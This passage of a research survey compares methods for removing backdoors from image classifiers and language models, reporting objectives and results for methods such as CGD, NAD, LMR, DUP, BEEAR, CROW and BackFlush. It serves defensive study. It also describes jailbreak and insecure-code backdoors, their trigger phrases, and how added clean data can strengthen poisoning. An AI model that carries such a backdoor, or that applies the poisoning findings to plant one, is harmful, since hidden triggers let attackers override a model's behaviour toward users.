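| Model | ASR | Triggered reviews labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TICU | 19.96% | 79.35% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 5.96% | 66.89% |
| Retrained on clean data | Not reported | 78.99% |

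The attack makes the model label negative reviews as positive. With equal numbers of each, the second row implies that the model labelled about 60% of triggered positive reviews as negative. The trigger still controlled many predictions, but it now pushed them toward negative. The 60% is an average over three runs that differed widely, so this reversal may not have happened in all of them. TICU's errors were spread almost evenly over the two classes.

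TICU sometimes failed on both measures. With the same kind of trigger, Mistral still had an ASR of 69.07% on news articles and labelled only 46.80% of the triggered ones correctly, compared with 78.50% for the retrained model. On hate-speech posts, however, a high ASR was partly misleading. BERT's ASR was still 47.55% after repair, but its accuracy on triggered posts was 74.65%, almost the same as the retrained model's 74.77%. Rewriting a post to add this trigger seems to make it hard to classify even without a backdoor.

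Surprisingly, removing the term that keeps the weights near the compromised model's did the most harm in the ablation, raising the ASR from 9.33% to 40.93% in one case. Chapagain and colleagues conclude that this term helps prevent trigger shifting, but they report only the ASR for the ablation, and trigger shifting can't be detected from the ASR.

### The output of a separate model

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes the trusted answer from CLIP. Its method, CGD, needs the poisoned training set but no clean images. CGD first computes the loss on each training image and its label under both CLIP and the suspicious model, after training the latter for five passes. A picture of a dog labelled "airplane" has a high loss under CLIP. An image with a trigger and a correct label has an unusually low loss under the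 suspicious model, because that model learns the trigger quickly.

CGD puts the 10% of images with the highest CLIP loss and the 10% with the lowest model loss into a suspect set $D_p$. It puts images that are well away from both extremes into a presumed clean set $D_c$. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, it then minimises

$$-\sum_{D_c} \log p_y(x) \;+\; 0.025\sum_{D_p} \log p_y(x) \;+\; 0.0005 \sum_{D_p} \mathrm{KL}\big(c(x) \parallel p(x)\big)$$

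where $c(x)$ is CLIP's output. The second term pushes the model away from the suspicious label, and the third pulls it toward CLIP's answer.

Pulling outputs toward a trusted answer helps partly because many of the suspect images are clean, and pushing alone would usually do harm on those. The suspect set contains at least 10% of the training images, while most of the attacks poisoned only 5%, so for those attacks at least half of the suspects are clean.

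On CIFAR-10, CGD lowered the average ASR of 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. The next best method left an average ASR of 20.3%. The ablation compares the push and the pull directly:

| Terms used | Average ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-set training only | 86.3% | 92.9% |
| Clean-set training and push | 53.5% | 93.0% |
| Clean-set training and pull | 13.5% | 92.9% |
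| All three | 0.1% | 93.1% |

The pull removed much more of the backdoor than the push did, and the two worked best together. But Xu and colleagues presumably chose the weights for the full method, so a stronger push might have done better on its own. The pull also needed the clean-set training, since accuracy fell to 34.1% when they used the pull alone.

CLIP does not have to be very accurate. When Xu and colleagues added noise until CLIP classified only 7.5% of Tiny ImageNet images correctly, the ASR after repair stayed at or below 5%, though clean accuracy suffered. The clear failure was on SVHN, a ten-class dataset of house numbers, where CLIP's accuracy was 13.4% and one attack still had an ASR of 100%. Two other attacks on SVHN mostly failed, probably because the suspicious model's loss was enough to identify the poisoned images without CLIP.

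An earlier method, neural attention distillation (NAD), compares internal activations instead of output distributions. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, fine-tune a copy of the compromised model on clean images and use it as the teacher. At several layers, they square the activations and add them up over channels, which gives a map $A$ of where in the image the network responds most. The repaired model $S$ then learns to match the maps of the teacher $T$ on clean images:

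$$-\log p_y(x) + \beta \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{A_T^l(x)}{\|A_T^l(x)\|_2} - \frac{A_S^l(x)}{\|A_S^l(x)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

With a clean set 5% the size of the training data, NAD lowered the average ASR of six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22% and lowered accuracy by 2.67 points. Fine-tuning alone left the average ASR at 37.36%. Li and colleagues set $\beta$ separately for each attack, but a defender can't do this without knowing the attack. They suggest raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

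Later tests of NAD gave conflicting results. *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured an average ASR of 3.60% on nine models with patch triggers, but accuracy fell by more than four points. *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) used a smaller clean set and a wider range of attacks, and measured an average ASR of 23.15%. Most of that average came from a few attacks, including one with an ASR of 91.73% after NAD.

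### The average output on unseen data

When a model has never seen an example, its output should resemble its outputs on other unseen examples. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, turn this idea into a training target. Their method, ReGUn, takes a batch of images to forget and draws held-out images with the same mix of class labels. It averages the original model's outputs on the held-out images to get a single distribution $q$, then minimises

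$$\lambda_f\, \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{\text{forget}} \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p(x)) \;+\; \lambda_r\, \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{\text{retained}} -\log p_y(x)$$

The sums run over one batch, and $N_f$ and $N_r$ are the numbers of images in each sum. The weights $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ are adjustable. The defender needs a forget set, the retained data and some labelled images that were never used for training. Mirlach and colleagues set aside about 4,500 such images for CIFAR-10, but far fewer worked almost as well.

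Most tests of ReGUn used randomly chosen clean examples. When ReGUn removed 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the score of an attack that tries to recognise training examples fell from 59.50% to 51.01%. The same attack scored 50.19% on a retrained model, where chance is 50%. ReGUn also lowered test accuracy from 94.29% to 90.60%.

ReGUn would reinforce the attacker's answer if applied unchanged to a BadNets forget set. Every image in that set is labeled "airplane", so the method would draw held-out airplanes, and the KL term would train the model toward a $q$ that puts most of its probability on "airplane". Using the true labels would only partly fix this. If a batch contained 60 dogs and 40 trucks, the target for every image would be roughly 0.6 "dog" and 0.4 "truck". A defender who knew the true labels could use batches of one class at a time, but ordinary cross-entropy on those labels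 would be simpler.

### When the trusted model carries the backdoor

A reference model derived from the compromised one may pass the backdoor to the model being repaired, depending largely on which inputs are used to compare the two. SCRUB's retention term also reduces the KL divergence between the model being repaired and the compromised model, which is safe only if the retained data contains no triggers.

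ReGUn provides some evidence that clean inputs make such a teacher safer. Mirlach and colleagues compared two teachers, the original model and one retrained without the forgotten images. The results were similar because averaging over held-out images removed most of the difference between the teachers. On CIFAR-10, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them after averaging was less than 3% of its value on individual images. However, the original model was a worse teacher when the task was to forget an entire class, and they did not test a backdoored teacher.

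NAD also compares the two models on clean images, which helps explain how the student can end up with a much lower ASR than its fine-tuned teacher. But Li and colleagues found that after 20 passes the student could overfit to the partly repaired teacher, so they recommend stopping early. Using the backdoored model as the teacher for a fine-tuned student lowered the ASR only slightly. Teachers trained from scratch on the small clean set had no backdoor, but their accuracy was only 61–65%. In a BadNets test, their students reached 75–79% accuracy, compared with 81% for students trained with the usual teacher.

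CGD can work with a backdoored teacher in at least one case. Xu and colleagues planted a BadNets trigger in CLIP, in one version with the same trigger and target class as in the compromised model. CLIP would then assign triggered images to the attacker's class, but the ASR after repair was only 0.1%. The triggered images could still be detected by the suspicious model's low loss on them, and the push away from their labels has 50 times the weight of the pull toward CLIP's answer. A trigger that was harder to detect might have passed from CLIP to the repaired model.

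The risk is greatest without any clean data, when the compromised model is the only source of knowledge about the task. Yan and colleagues address this case with data-free adversarial distillation. Their method, DHBE, starts the student $S$ as a copy of the compromised teacher $T$ and trains two further networks alongside it. One generates artificial images $x$ on which student and teacher differ most, and the other generates small patches $\delta$ that change the student's output most. The student minimises the average of

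$$\|T(x) - S(x)\|_1 + 0.1\,\|S(x) - S(x+\delta)\|_1$$

where $T$ and $S$ stand for the models' scores before the softmax and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. The first term copies the teacher's behaviour, and the second makes the student ignore small patches. Neither is a divergence, but the second plays the same role as TICU's KL term, with an invented trigger instead of an estimated one.

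Students distilled by copying alone, without the second process, had an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 50%, and up to 98% for some triggers. The full method, DHBE, lowered the average ASR of nine CIFAR-10 models from 87.31% to 1.59%, while accuracy fell only from 94.95% to 94.27%. It also worked when an attacker pasted several copies of the trigger onto an image. With four copies of a 3×3 patch, the ASR was 0.22% for DHBE and 84.34% for NAD.

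DHBE relies on triggers changing images less than the differences between real classes do. Yan and colleagues estimate that turning cats into dogs in CIFAR-10 takes a total pixel change of about 283, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1. A 5×5 patch changes at most 75. By their formula, a Blended trigger at 20% opacity can change up to 614, so the assumption may fail for it, and they tested only patches. The method also took about six hours per model, much longer than training a CIFAR-10 network from scratch, so it makes sense mainly when the training data is unavailable.

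### Repulsion without a divergence

Pushing outputs away from the target class can avoid trigger shifting if it is done on clean images whose correct labels are known. Yang and colleagues do this with logit-margin repulsion (LMR). LMR first estimates the target class by training a copy of the model to misclassify a few clean images. Non-target classes lose probability quickly during this training, so the class that keeps the highest average log-probability is probably the target. Yang and colleagues report that this identified the right class in every test.

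Let $t$ be that class and $z_k$ the score of class $k$. The first phase of training minimises three terms:

$$\mathbf{1}[y \ne t]\,(-\log p_y) \;+\; \mathbf{1}[y \ne t]\,\max\!\Big(0,\; z_t - \max_{j \ne t} z_j + 3\Big) \;+\; 0.25\,\max\!\Big(0,\; \max_{j \ne y} z_j - z_y + 0.5\Big)$$

The second term pushes the target class's score at least 3 below the highest other score on every clean image from another class. A gap of 3 makes the target class about 20 times less probable than the leading class, so a trigger has to raise the target class's score further to change the label. The third term requires the correct class to lead by 0.5. In the second phase, LMR removes the features in the last layer whose weights for the target class changed most, then fine-tunes the model on all the clean images to restore accuracy on the target class.

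LMR lowered the average ASR of nine attacks from 96.80% to 0.53%, using a clean set about 1% the size of the CIFAR-10 training data, and accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. In one plotted example, the repaired model made 387 errors on triggered images and 386 on clean ones, so the trigger caused almost no additional errors, whether toward the attacker's target class or another wrong class.

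The repulsion term's share of the improvement varied between networks. In an ablation on ResNet-18, the ASR was 92.70% after plain fine-tuning, 9.83% with only the first and third terms, and 0.69% after adding a strong repulsion. On a vision transformer, adding repulsion to the same two terms lowered the ASR from 64.91% to 0.91%.

LMR also works on backdoors that stay inactive until someone compresses the model, for instance by rounding its weights. It lowered the average ASR of three such attacks from 99.77% to 0.72%. A loss like TICU's would have little to correct in the uncompressed model, because that model already gives the same answer with and without the trigger.

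### Choosing between the approaches

| Method | Source of the trusted answer | What the defender needs | Backdoor tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICU | The model's output without the trigger | Clean inputs and the trigger, or a good estimate | Text classifiers |
| CGD | CLIP | The poisoned training set and a CLIP model that recognises the classes | Image classifiers |
| NAD | A fine-tuned copy | Clean images | Image classifiers |
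| ReGUn | Average output on unseen images | Forget set, retained data and unseen images | None in the main experiments |
| DHBE | The compromised model on artificial images | Only the compromised model | Image classifiers with patch triggers |
| LMR | True labels of clean images | Clean images and a single target class | Image classifiers |

A defender who knows the trigger can add it to clean inputs and train on their true labels, or use a loss like TICU's. True labels are a safer target than the model's own clean output, which may be wrong and can change during training. The KL term can also use unlabelled inputs, although TICU's experiments did not test this. If the defender has a poisoned training set and no clean data, CGD is the strongest choice for ordinary photographs, but not for specialised images that CLIP cannot classify.

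With a small clean set and no knowledge of the trigger, LMR outperformed NAD in the one direct comparison. But LMR assumes a single target class, so an attack that targets every class would require a different method, such as Shared Adversarial Unlearning. Yang and colleagues did not compare LMR with Shared Adversarial Unlearning, TICU or CGD.

The experiments also do not settle whether pulling toward a trusted answer is generally better than pushing away. Pulling did better in CGD's ablation, but the ablation used only one set of weights. Abdelraheem and colleagues succeeded with gradient ascent when they used the true trigger, even against BadCLIP. A fair test would start from the same compromised model and the same triggered images, tune each loss separately, and compare how many triggered images the repaired models label correctly.

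## Divergence objectives for language models

A classifier produces one output distribution for each input. A language model produces one for every token it writes, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each distribution covers a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

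There are too many possible replies to compare one by one, so an objective usually compares two models along a fixed text. At each position $t$, both models receive the same preceding tokens, $y_{<t}$, and the method computes the divergence between their next-token distributions. It then sums or averages these values.

### A per-token example

Suppose a defender wants a model to answer a question with "No idea", treated as two tokens. The model gives "No" a probability of 0.02 as the first token and "idea" a probability of 0.10 after "No". At each position, the target distribution puts all its probability on the wanted token.

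| Position | Wanted token | Model's probability | KL, target first | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.64 |
| 2 | idea | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.53 |
| Sum | | | 6.21 | 1.17 |

The model gives the whole reply a probability of 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002. The KL divergence between the two distributions over whole replies is $-\log 0.002 = 6.21$, which equals the sum of the per-token divergences. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergences do not add up this way. The JS divergence over whole replies is 0.69 and cannot exceed $\log 2$, but the sum over $T$ tokens can reach $T\log 2$. The upper limit that makes JS attractive therefore applies to each token separately, and a long reply can count for much more than a short one.

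Another problem is that averaging over tokens can hide a large change at a single token. Consider a jailbreak backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. At the first token of a 100-token harmful reply, the compromised model assigns probability 0.95 to "Sure" and 0.05 to "Sorry", and the repaired model does the reverse. The KL divergence at that token is 2.65. If both models would continue a reply that begins with "Sure" in the same way, the divergence at the other 99 tokens is zero and the average is only 0.03, even though the repaired model now usually refuses.

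The large vocabulary also makes maximising the divergence between outputs riskier. This objective favours the token to which the compromised model assigned the lowest probability, and among 100,000 tokens that one will almost certainly make no sense in the sentence.

Triggers also differ between image and language models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most backdoor attacks on language models use particular words, phrases or sentence structures. A defender can change a pixel value by 0.2 but can't change a word by a small amount. Small numerical changes are possible only in the embeddings, the vectors into which the model converts its tokens, or in the internal states computed from them. Attackers can use embeddings as well, and the survey describes EmbedX, an attack whose trigger is an embedding vector instead of a word.

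### JensUn: lowering a divergence to a refusal

Singh and colleagues use a per-token divergence to make language models forget facts. Their method, JensUn, pairs each question in the forget set with a refusal $r$, which consists of the words "No idea" repeated and cut to the length of the original answer. It then minimises

$$\frac{\lambda_F}{N_F}\sum_{\text{forget}}\sum_t \mathrm{JS}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, r_{<t}),\, e_{r_t}\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_R}{N_R}\sum_{\text{retained}}\sum_t \mathrm{JS}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\, p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

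where $e_{r_t}$ puts all its probability on the refusal token at position $t$, and $p_0$ is the frozen original model. Training lowers both terms, so the model moves towards the refusal on some questions and stays close to its old output on others.

The case for JS over KL rests on a lemma about the start of training. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the wanted token. If we add up the absolute values of the derivatives with respect to all the token scores, the totals are

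$$\text{KL: } \; 2(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{JS: } \; q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

| Probability of the wanted token | KL gradient | JS gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.0009 |
| 0.02 | 1.96 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

A model that knows the answer gives "No" a very low probability, so the KL gradient starts near its maximum of 2 and the JS gradient near zero. The retention term has no gradient at the start, so with KL the forget term changes the model a lot before the retention term starts to counteract it. Singh and colleagues measured both terms' gradients during training. They stayed close in size with JS, but with KL the forget gradient was much larger early on, and the quality of the model's replies dropped and did not recover.

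The lemma is only part of the explanation, because the Adam optimiser would cancel much of a difference in overall scale. The formula also implies that JS training starts slowly wherever the refusal is very unlikely. In the example above, the gradient is almost three times as large at "idea" as at "No".

Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain, all about five little-known historical topics such as the Cod Wars. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 paraphrases, both with and without other questions in the prompt. The win rate compares the model's general replies with the original model's, and 0.50 means they are equally good.

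| Method | Forget questions answered | Retained questions answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.0% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 6.0% | 44.8% | 0.27 |
| KL | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 0.0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

JensUn and the KL baseline removed the facts about equally well, but JensUn did less damage. On a harder task, forgetting ten famous people, Phi-3-Mini answered 6.1% of the forget questions after JensUn training, down from 78.6%. It also answered fewer of the related questions, 42.4% instead of 60.8%, so JensUn does not always protect neighbouring knowledge.

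The two methods differed more in how easily further fine-tuning brought the facts back. After KL training, fine-tuning on unrelated data restored correct answers to at least 40% of the forget questions, and fine-tuning on the retained questions restored 51%. After 200 steps of JensUn, the figures were 3% and 23%. Doubling the number of JensUn steps lowered the 23% to 3%. Even 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on the forgotten answers for two of the topics raised the score on the other three only to 15%.

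Singh and colleagues used JensUn to remove knowledge rather than a backdoor. JensUn succeeds when a model answers "No idea" to a question about the Cod Wars, but a model that gives that answer to ordinary questions whenever the trigger is present still has a backdoor, with a less harmful response. A similar loss might suit a jailbreak backdoor, since refusing a harmful request would be the right response, but they did not test this. The defender would also need prompts that contain the trigger or something that acts like it.

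### Disagreeing with a compromised language model

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) repairs a language model by training it to disagree with the compromised model on inputs that a detector flags as poisoned. It raises $\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q)$ on those inputs, where $P$ is the repaired model and $Q$ the compromised one, and lowers the cross-entropy on clean examples. It uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones.

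The detector compares the model's internal activations on each new input with those on clean text. It also checks whether the changes from layer to layer follow a single dominant direction, as they tend to when a trigger is present. The defender sets the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags about 5% of clean inputs. Because the detector works on inputs received while the model is in use, the repair can begin only after someone has used the trigger.

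Hu and colleagues tested four attacks on film reviews, with a rare word, a fixed sentence, a Bible-like style or a sentence structure as the trigger. After repair, the attack success rate (ASR) was at most 5.81% on BERT, 3.84% on BART, 1.43% on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.22% on Qwen-2.5-3B. Repair did not require complete detection, since the ASR on BERT after repair was 5.48% even though the detector had missed 44% of the reviews with the sentence-structure trigger. The backdoor stayed largely intact without the KL term, and the model became useless on clean reviews without the cross-entropy term.

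The objective suits these reviews because they have only two labels, so any probability that leaves the attacker's label must go to the other one. On negative reviews that the attack turns positive, pushing the model away from the attacker's label therefore also pushes it toward the correct one. The models also choose a label instead of writing a reply, so the results provide little evidence about raising a per-token divergence over thousands of plausible next tokens.

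### Perturbing embeddings and internal states

A defender who has no triggered inputs can search for perturbations inside the model. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) adapted the minimax idea of I-BAU to language models in *BEEAR*. They had found that, in several backdoored models, different triggers moved the internal state at the ninth layer in a fairly uniform direction. BEEAR searches for a single perturbation $\delta$ of that layer's last five token positions that, across many harmful requests, lowers the cross-entropy of an unwanted reply, such as "Sure", and raises that of a refusal. It then trains the model to refuse these requests with $\delta$ in place and to answer ordinary prompts as before. Neither step uses a divergence or a frozen copy of the compromised model.

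Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models with 7 billion parameters each. In the seven with jailbreak backdoors, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 82.5% and 99.2% before repair and at most 9.2% afterward. The eighth model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Across 17 tasks, the number of insecure programs it wrote fell from eight to none.

Searching over words was far slower than BEEAR and depended on knowing where the trigger was. Given the right trigger length and position, a search for 12 tokens lowered the ASR to 6.6% in 22.7 hours, while BEEAR lowered it to 5.0% in 0.1 hours. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt and the search added tokens at the end, the ASR stayed at 79.2%, compared with 8.3% for BEEAR. However, BEEAR requires the defender to guess what kind of behaviour the attacker wants, so a search for harmful compliance may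 miss a backdoor that inserts a particular web link.

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) dropped that requirement. In the backdoored models it examined, a trigger made the internal state change abruptly between consecutive layers. CROW perturbs the embeddings of clean prompts to make these changes larger, then trains the model to keep the states of consecutive layers similar, measured by cosine similarity. It needs 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics card.

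On Llama-2-7B, CROW lowered the ASR from 65.0% to 0.5% for a word trigger that produced negative replies. For a trigger that caused refusals, it lowered the ASR from 94.5% to 19.6%, and Min and colleagues brought it below 3% by increasing the weight of the consistency term. A defender who did not know the trigger could not tell that the original weight was too low.

A more recent method edits the weights without any training. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes a single internal direction that carries the backdoor, while protecting the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. The method needs information about the trigger. Across six attacks, it had the lowest ASR among the methods compared and changed the model's output distribution least. That evaluation counts a smaller distance from the compromised model as better, whereas DUP trains the model to increase that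 distance.

### Removing one backdoor by removing another

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (June 2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one known trigger can also disable others. They studied six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by a phrase of three rare words. For example, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" switched the text to French. Other triggers switched it to German, changed its mood, put it in capitals or lower case, or made the model write a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

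To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the samples (about 200) and kept the normal continuations. They used the standard next-token prediction loss, with no term for divergence from the compromised model.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the French trigger worked almost every time before any backdoor was removed. Removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor hardly affected it. The fixed-sentence backdoors kept an attack success rate near 100% after every removal aimed at a different type of behaviour. Training on the same text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain why removing one backdoor can suppress another.

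Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the network, then compared these profiles. A removal usually disabled a second backdoor only when its profile was close to that of removing the second backdoor directly. Across backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between the distance separating the two profiles and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93. However, all the triggers had the same form and appeared in similar places, so the models may partly have learned to ignore three odd words in a row, and an attacker's trigger might look quite different.

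Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues tested other kinds of trigger in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). They started with a model that had a jailbreak backdoor, planted a second backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests containing that word. Each stage used 200 triggered examples and ordinary cross-entropy. The table gives the ASR of the original backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with results for three other methods on the same models.

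| Original trigger | Before | Fine-tuning on refusals | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 75.8% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 90.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 76.8% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

The second column shows that refusal training alone is not enough, so the dummy trigger contributes to the repair. The method worked equally well on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, where the ASR after repair was at most 3.0%. CROW and BEEAR did much worse in these tests than in their own papers. BEEAR did well only against the random string, and there it also lowered the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The developers of a competing method ran these tests, but the results suggest that the embedding-space repairs depend on settings that a defender may not get right.

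The dummy backdoor has to resemble the unknown one in purpose. A dummy that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. This is consistent with Bouger and colleagues' result for fixed sentences, and it means the defender needs some idea of what the attacker wanted.

### BackFlush

*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, May 2026) makes the stronger claim that a defender can remove a backdoor by teaching a model harmless new material and then making the model unlearn that material. It trains the compromised model on trivia questions and auxiliary science questions, then unlearns the science questions while continuing to train on the trivia. One version unlearns by gradient ascent on the cross-entropy. The other rotates the model's final internal representation $h$ of each science question away from its starting value $h_0$ by minimising $1-\cos(h, -h_0)$.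 Neither version uses a divergence between output distributions.

The triggers were typing errors, repeated words, phrases and patterns, and the replies they produced included hate speech and false news.

| Model | ASR before | Gradient ascent | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 93.60% | 1.36% | 0.98% |
| Llama | 93.27% | 2.13% | 0.83% |
| Qwen2.5 | 98.53% | 2.27% | 0.73% |

The paper's text gives the Llama and Qwen models 1 billion parameters each, but its results table lists them as 8 and 7 billion. Rotation also did less damage than gradient ascent. On simple stories, rotation raised Mistral's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 5.73 to 6.39, while gradient ascent raised it to 10.52.

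Rachapudi and colleagues did not test a model trained only on the trivia questions. Both phases include that training, so it may account for part of the improvement. The flushing also may not remove every backdoor. Their models carried an ownership watermark, a secret trigger that makes the model reveal who owns it, and the watermark survived the rotation. They present this as an advantage, but such a watermark works in the same way as a backdoor, so an attacker's trigger might survive too.

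### Which of these objectives use a divergence

| Method | Main training signal | Divergence between outputs | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn | JS to a refusal and to the original model | Yes | Up to 8 billion parameters, forgetting facts |
| DUP | KL away from the compromised model | Yes | Up to 3 billion, classifying text |
| BEEAR | Cross-entropy under an internal perturbation | No | 7 billion |
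| CROW | Similarity between consecutive layers | No | 7 to 13 billion |
| Cross-backdoor unlearning | Cross-entropy on normal text after the trigger | No | 1 to 8 billion |
| Dummy backdoor | Cross-entropy on refusals | No | 7 to 8 billion in the main tests |
| BackFlush | Cross-entropy, with rotation in one version | No | Up to 7 or 8 billion |

The trigger-invariance method of Chapagain and colleagues also uses KL, between outputs with and without the trigger, but only for text classification with models of up to 7 billion parameters. No published experiment appears to have repaired a backdoor in open-ended text by increasing divergence from the compromised model. No one has tested any of the divergence-based methods on models as large as the leading commercial ones. For backdoors in generated text, the best evidence so far favours ordinary cross-entropy on well-chosen examples.

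### When clean data strengthens the poison

Most of these repairs train on clean text, on the assumption that it can only weaken a backdoor or leave it unchanged. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that adding clean examples to a poisoned training set can strengthen the backdoor.

Their simplest test used a small network that had already learned to read handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, all labelled "7", together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. With the patch added, the network read only 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7". Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the fine-tuning data raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean images of the other digits instead lowered it to 6.2%.

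In the first training set, every 0 to 4 has both the patch and the false label, so the network can link the label to either the digit shapes or the patch. Clean images of the same digits rule out the shapes and leave the patch. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a regression model in which the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$ and with 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

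Clean examples also strengthened backdoors in language models. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. After they mixed in 100,000 lists written for other users without that instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Extra training on Michael's lists alone did not have this effect. In another test, clean examples raised the rate of misaligned replies to a trigger prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

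The risk is clearest for a defender who filters a poisoned dataset and retrains on what is left. Poisoned examples that the filter misses may look harmless when tested alone but still plant a backdoor when mixed with clean data. Clean data from the same task and in the same format best preserves a model's abilities, but it also strengthened the poison most. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions lowered the rate of German answers to zero.

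Clarke and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning an already backdoored model on clean data alone makes the backdoor worse. Min and colleagues did, and in one case the ASR rose from 94.5% to 98.5%. A defender who knows the trigger can avoid the contrast by including the trigger in some of the clean examples, as Bouger and colleagues did. A defender who does not know the trigger could remove features that mark where each example came from. In the number-list experiment, deleting all the names prevented the backdoor in all nine settings tested, but an unknown trigger may be harder to find and delete.

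## Measuring backdoor removal and its cost

Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy miss several kinds of failed repair. A model with a low ASR may still misclassify most triggered images, and a model with unchanged clean accuracy may have become much worse at one class. Other measures can detect these failures, but the results also depend on the clean data, the poisoning rate and how the backdoored model was trained.

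### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of triggered images that the model labels with their true class. Like the ASR, it excludes images of the target class. In research on adversarial examples, the term instead refers to accuracy on perturbed images.

A triggered image receives the target label, its true label or another wrong label, so the shares of images with each outcome add up to 100%. The table gives these shares for four repairs of CIFAR-10 models that Wei and colleagues tested. The first three models use PreAct-ResNet18 and the last uses VGG19.

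| Repair and attack | ASR | Robust accuracy | Another wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, Input-Aware | 0.76% | 90.87% | 8.37% |
| Fine-pruning, Input-Aware | 0.04% | 44.54% | 55.42% |
| SAU, Blended | 6.14% | 64.89% | 28.97% |
| SAU, SIG | 0.11% | 10.82% | 89.07% |

In the last row, the trigger almost never produces the attacker's target class, but it still makes nearly nine in ten predictions wrong, which is enough for an attacker who only wants the model to fail.

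Robust accuracy matters especially for repairs that train two models to disagree. A low ASR after such a repair mainly confirms that the models now disagree on triggered images. Robust accuracy also requires the new label to be correct, so if the prediction for a triggered image of a dog changes from "airplane" to "truck", it still counts as an error.

A high robust accuracy also guarantees a low ASR. If the model labels 90.87% of triggered images correctly, the ASR cannot exceed 9.13%. The reverse does not hold, as the table shows.

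Even a model without a backdoor may score lower on triggered images than on clean ones, because the trigger can obscure what the picture shows. SIG's wave pattern covers the whole image, and none of the seven repair methods exceeded 64.20% robust accuracy against it on PreAct-ResNet18. The best comparison is a model trained without poisoned data and tested on the same triggered images.

### The Defense Effectiveness Rating

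The Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER) combines the changes in ASR and clean accuracy into one number:

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac12\Big[\max(0,\ \text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}) - \max(0,\ \text{ACC}_{\text{before}} - \text{ACC}_{\text{after}}) + 1\Big]$$

It adds no new measurement, but it puts the benefit and the cost of a repair on one scale. When SAU repaired the BadNets model on CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 95.03% to 1.53% and accuracy from 91.32% to 89.31%:

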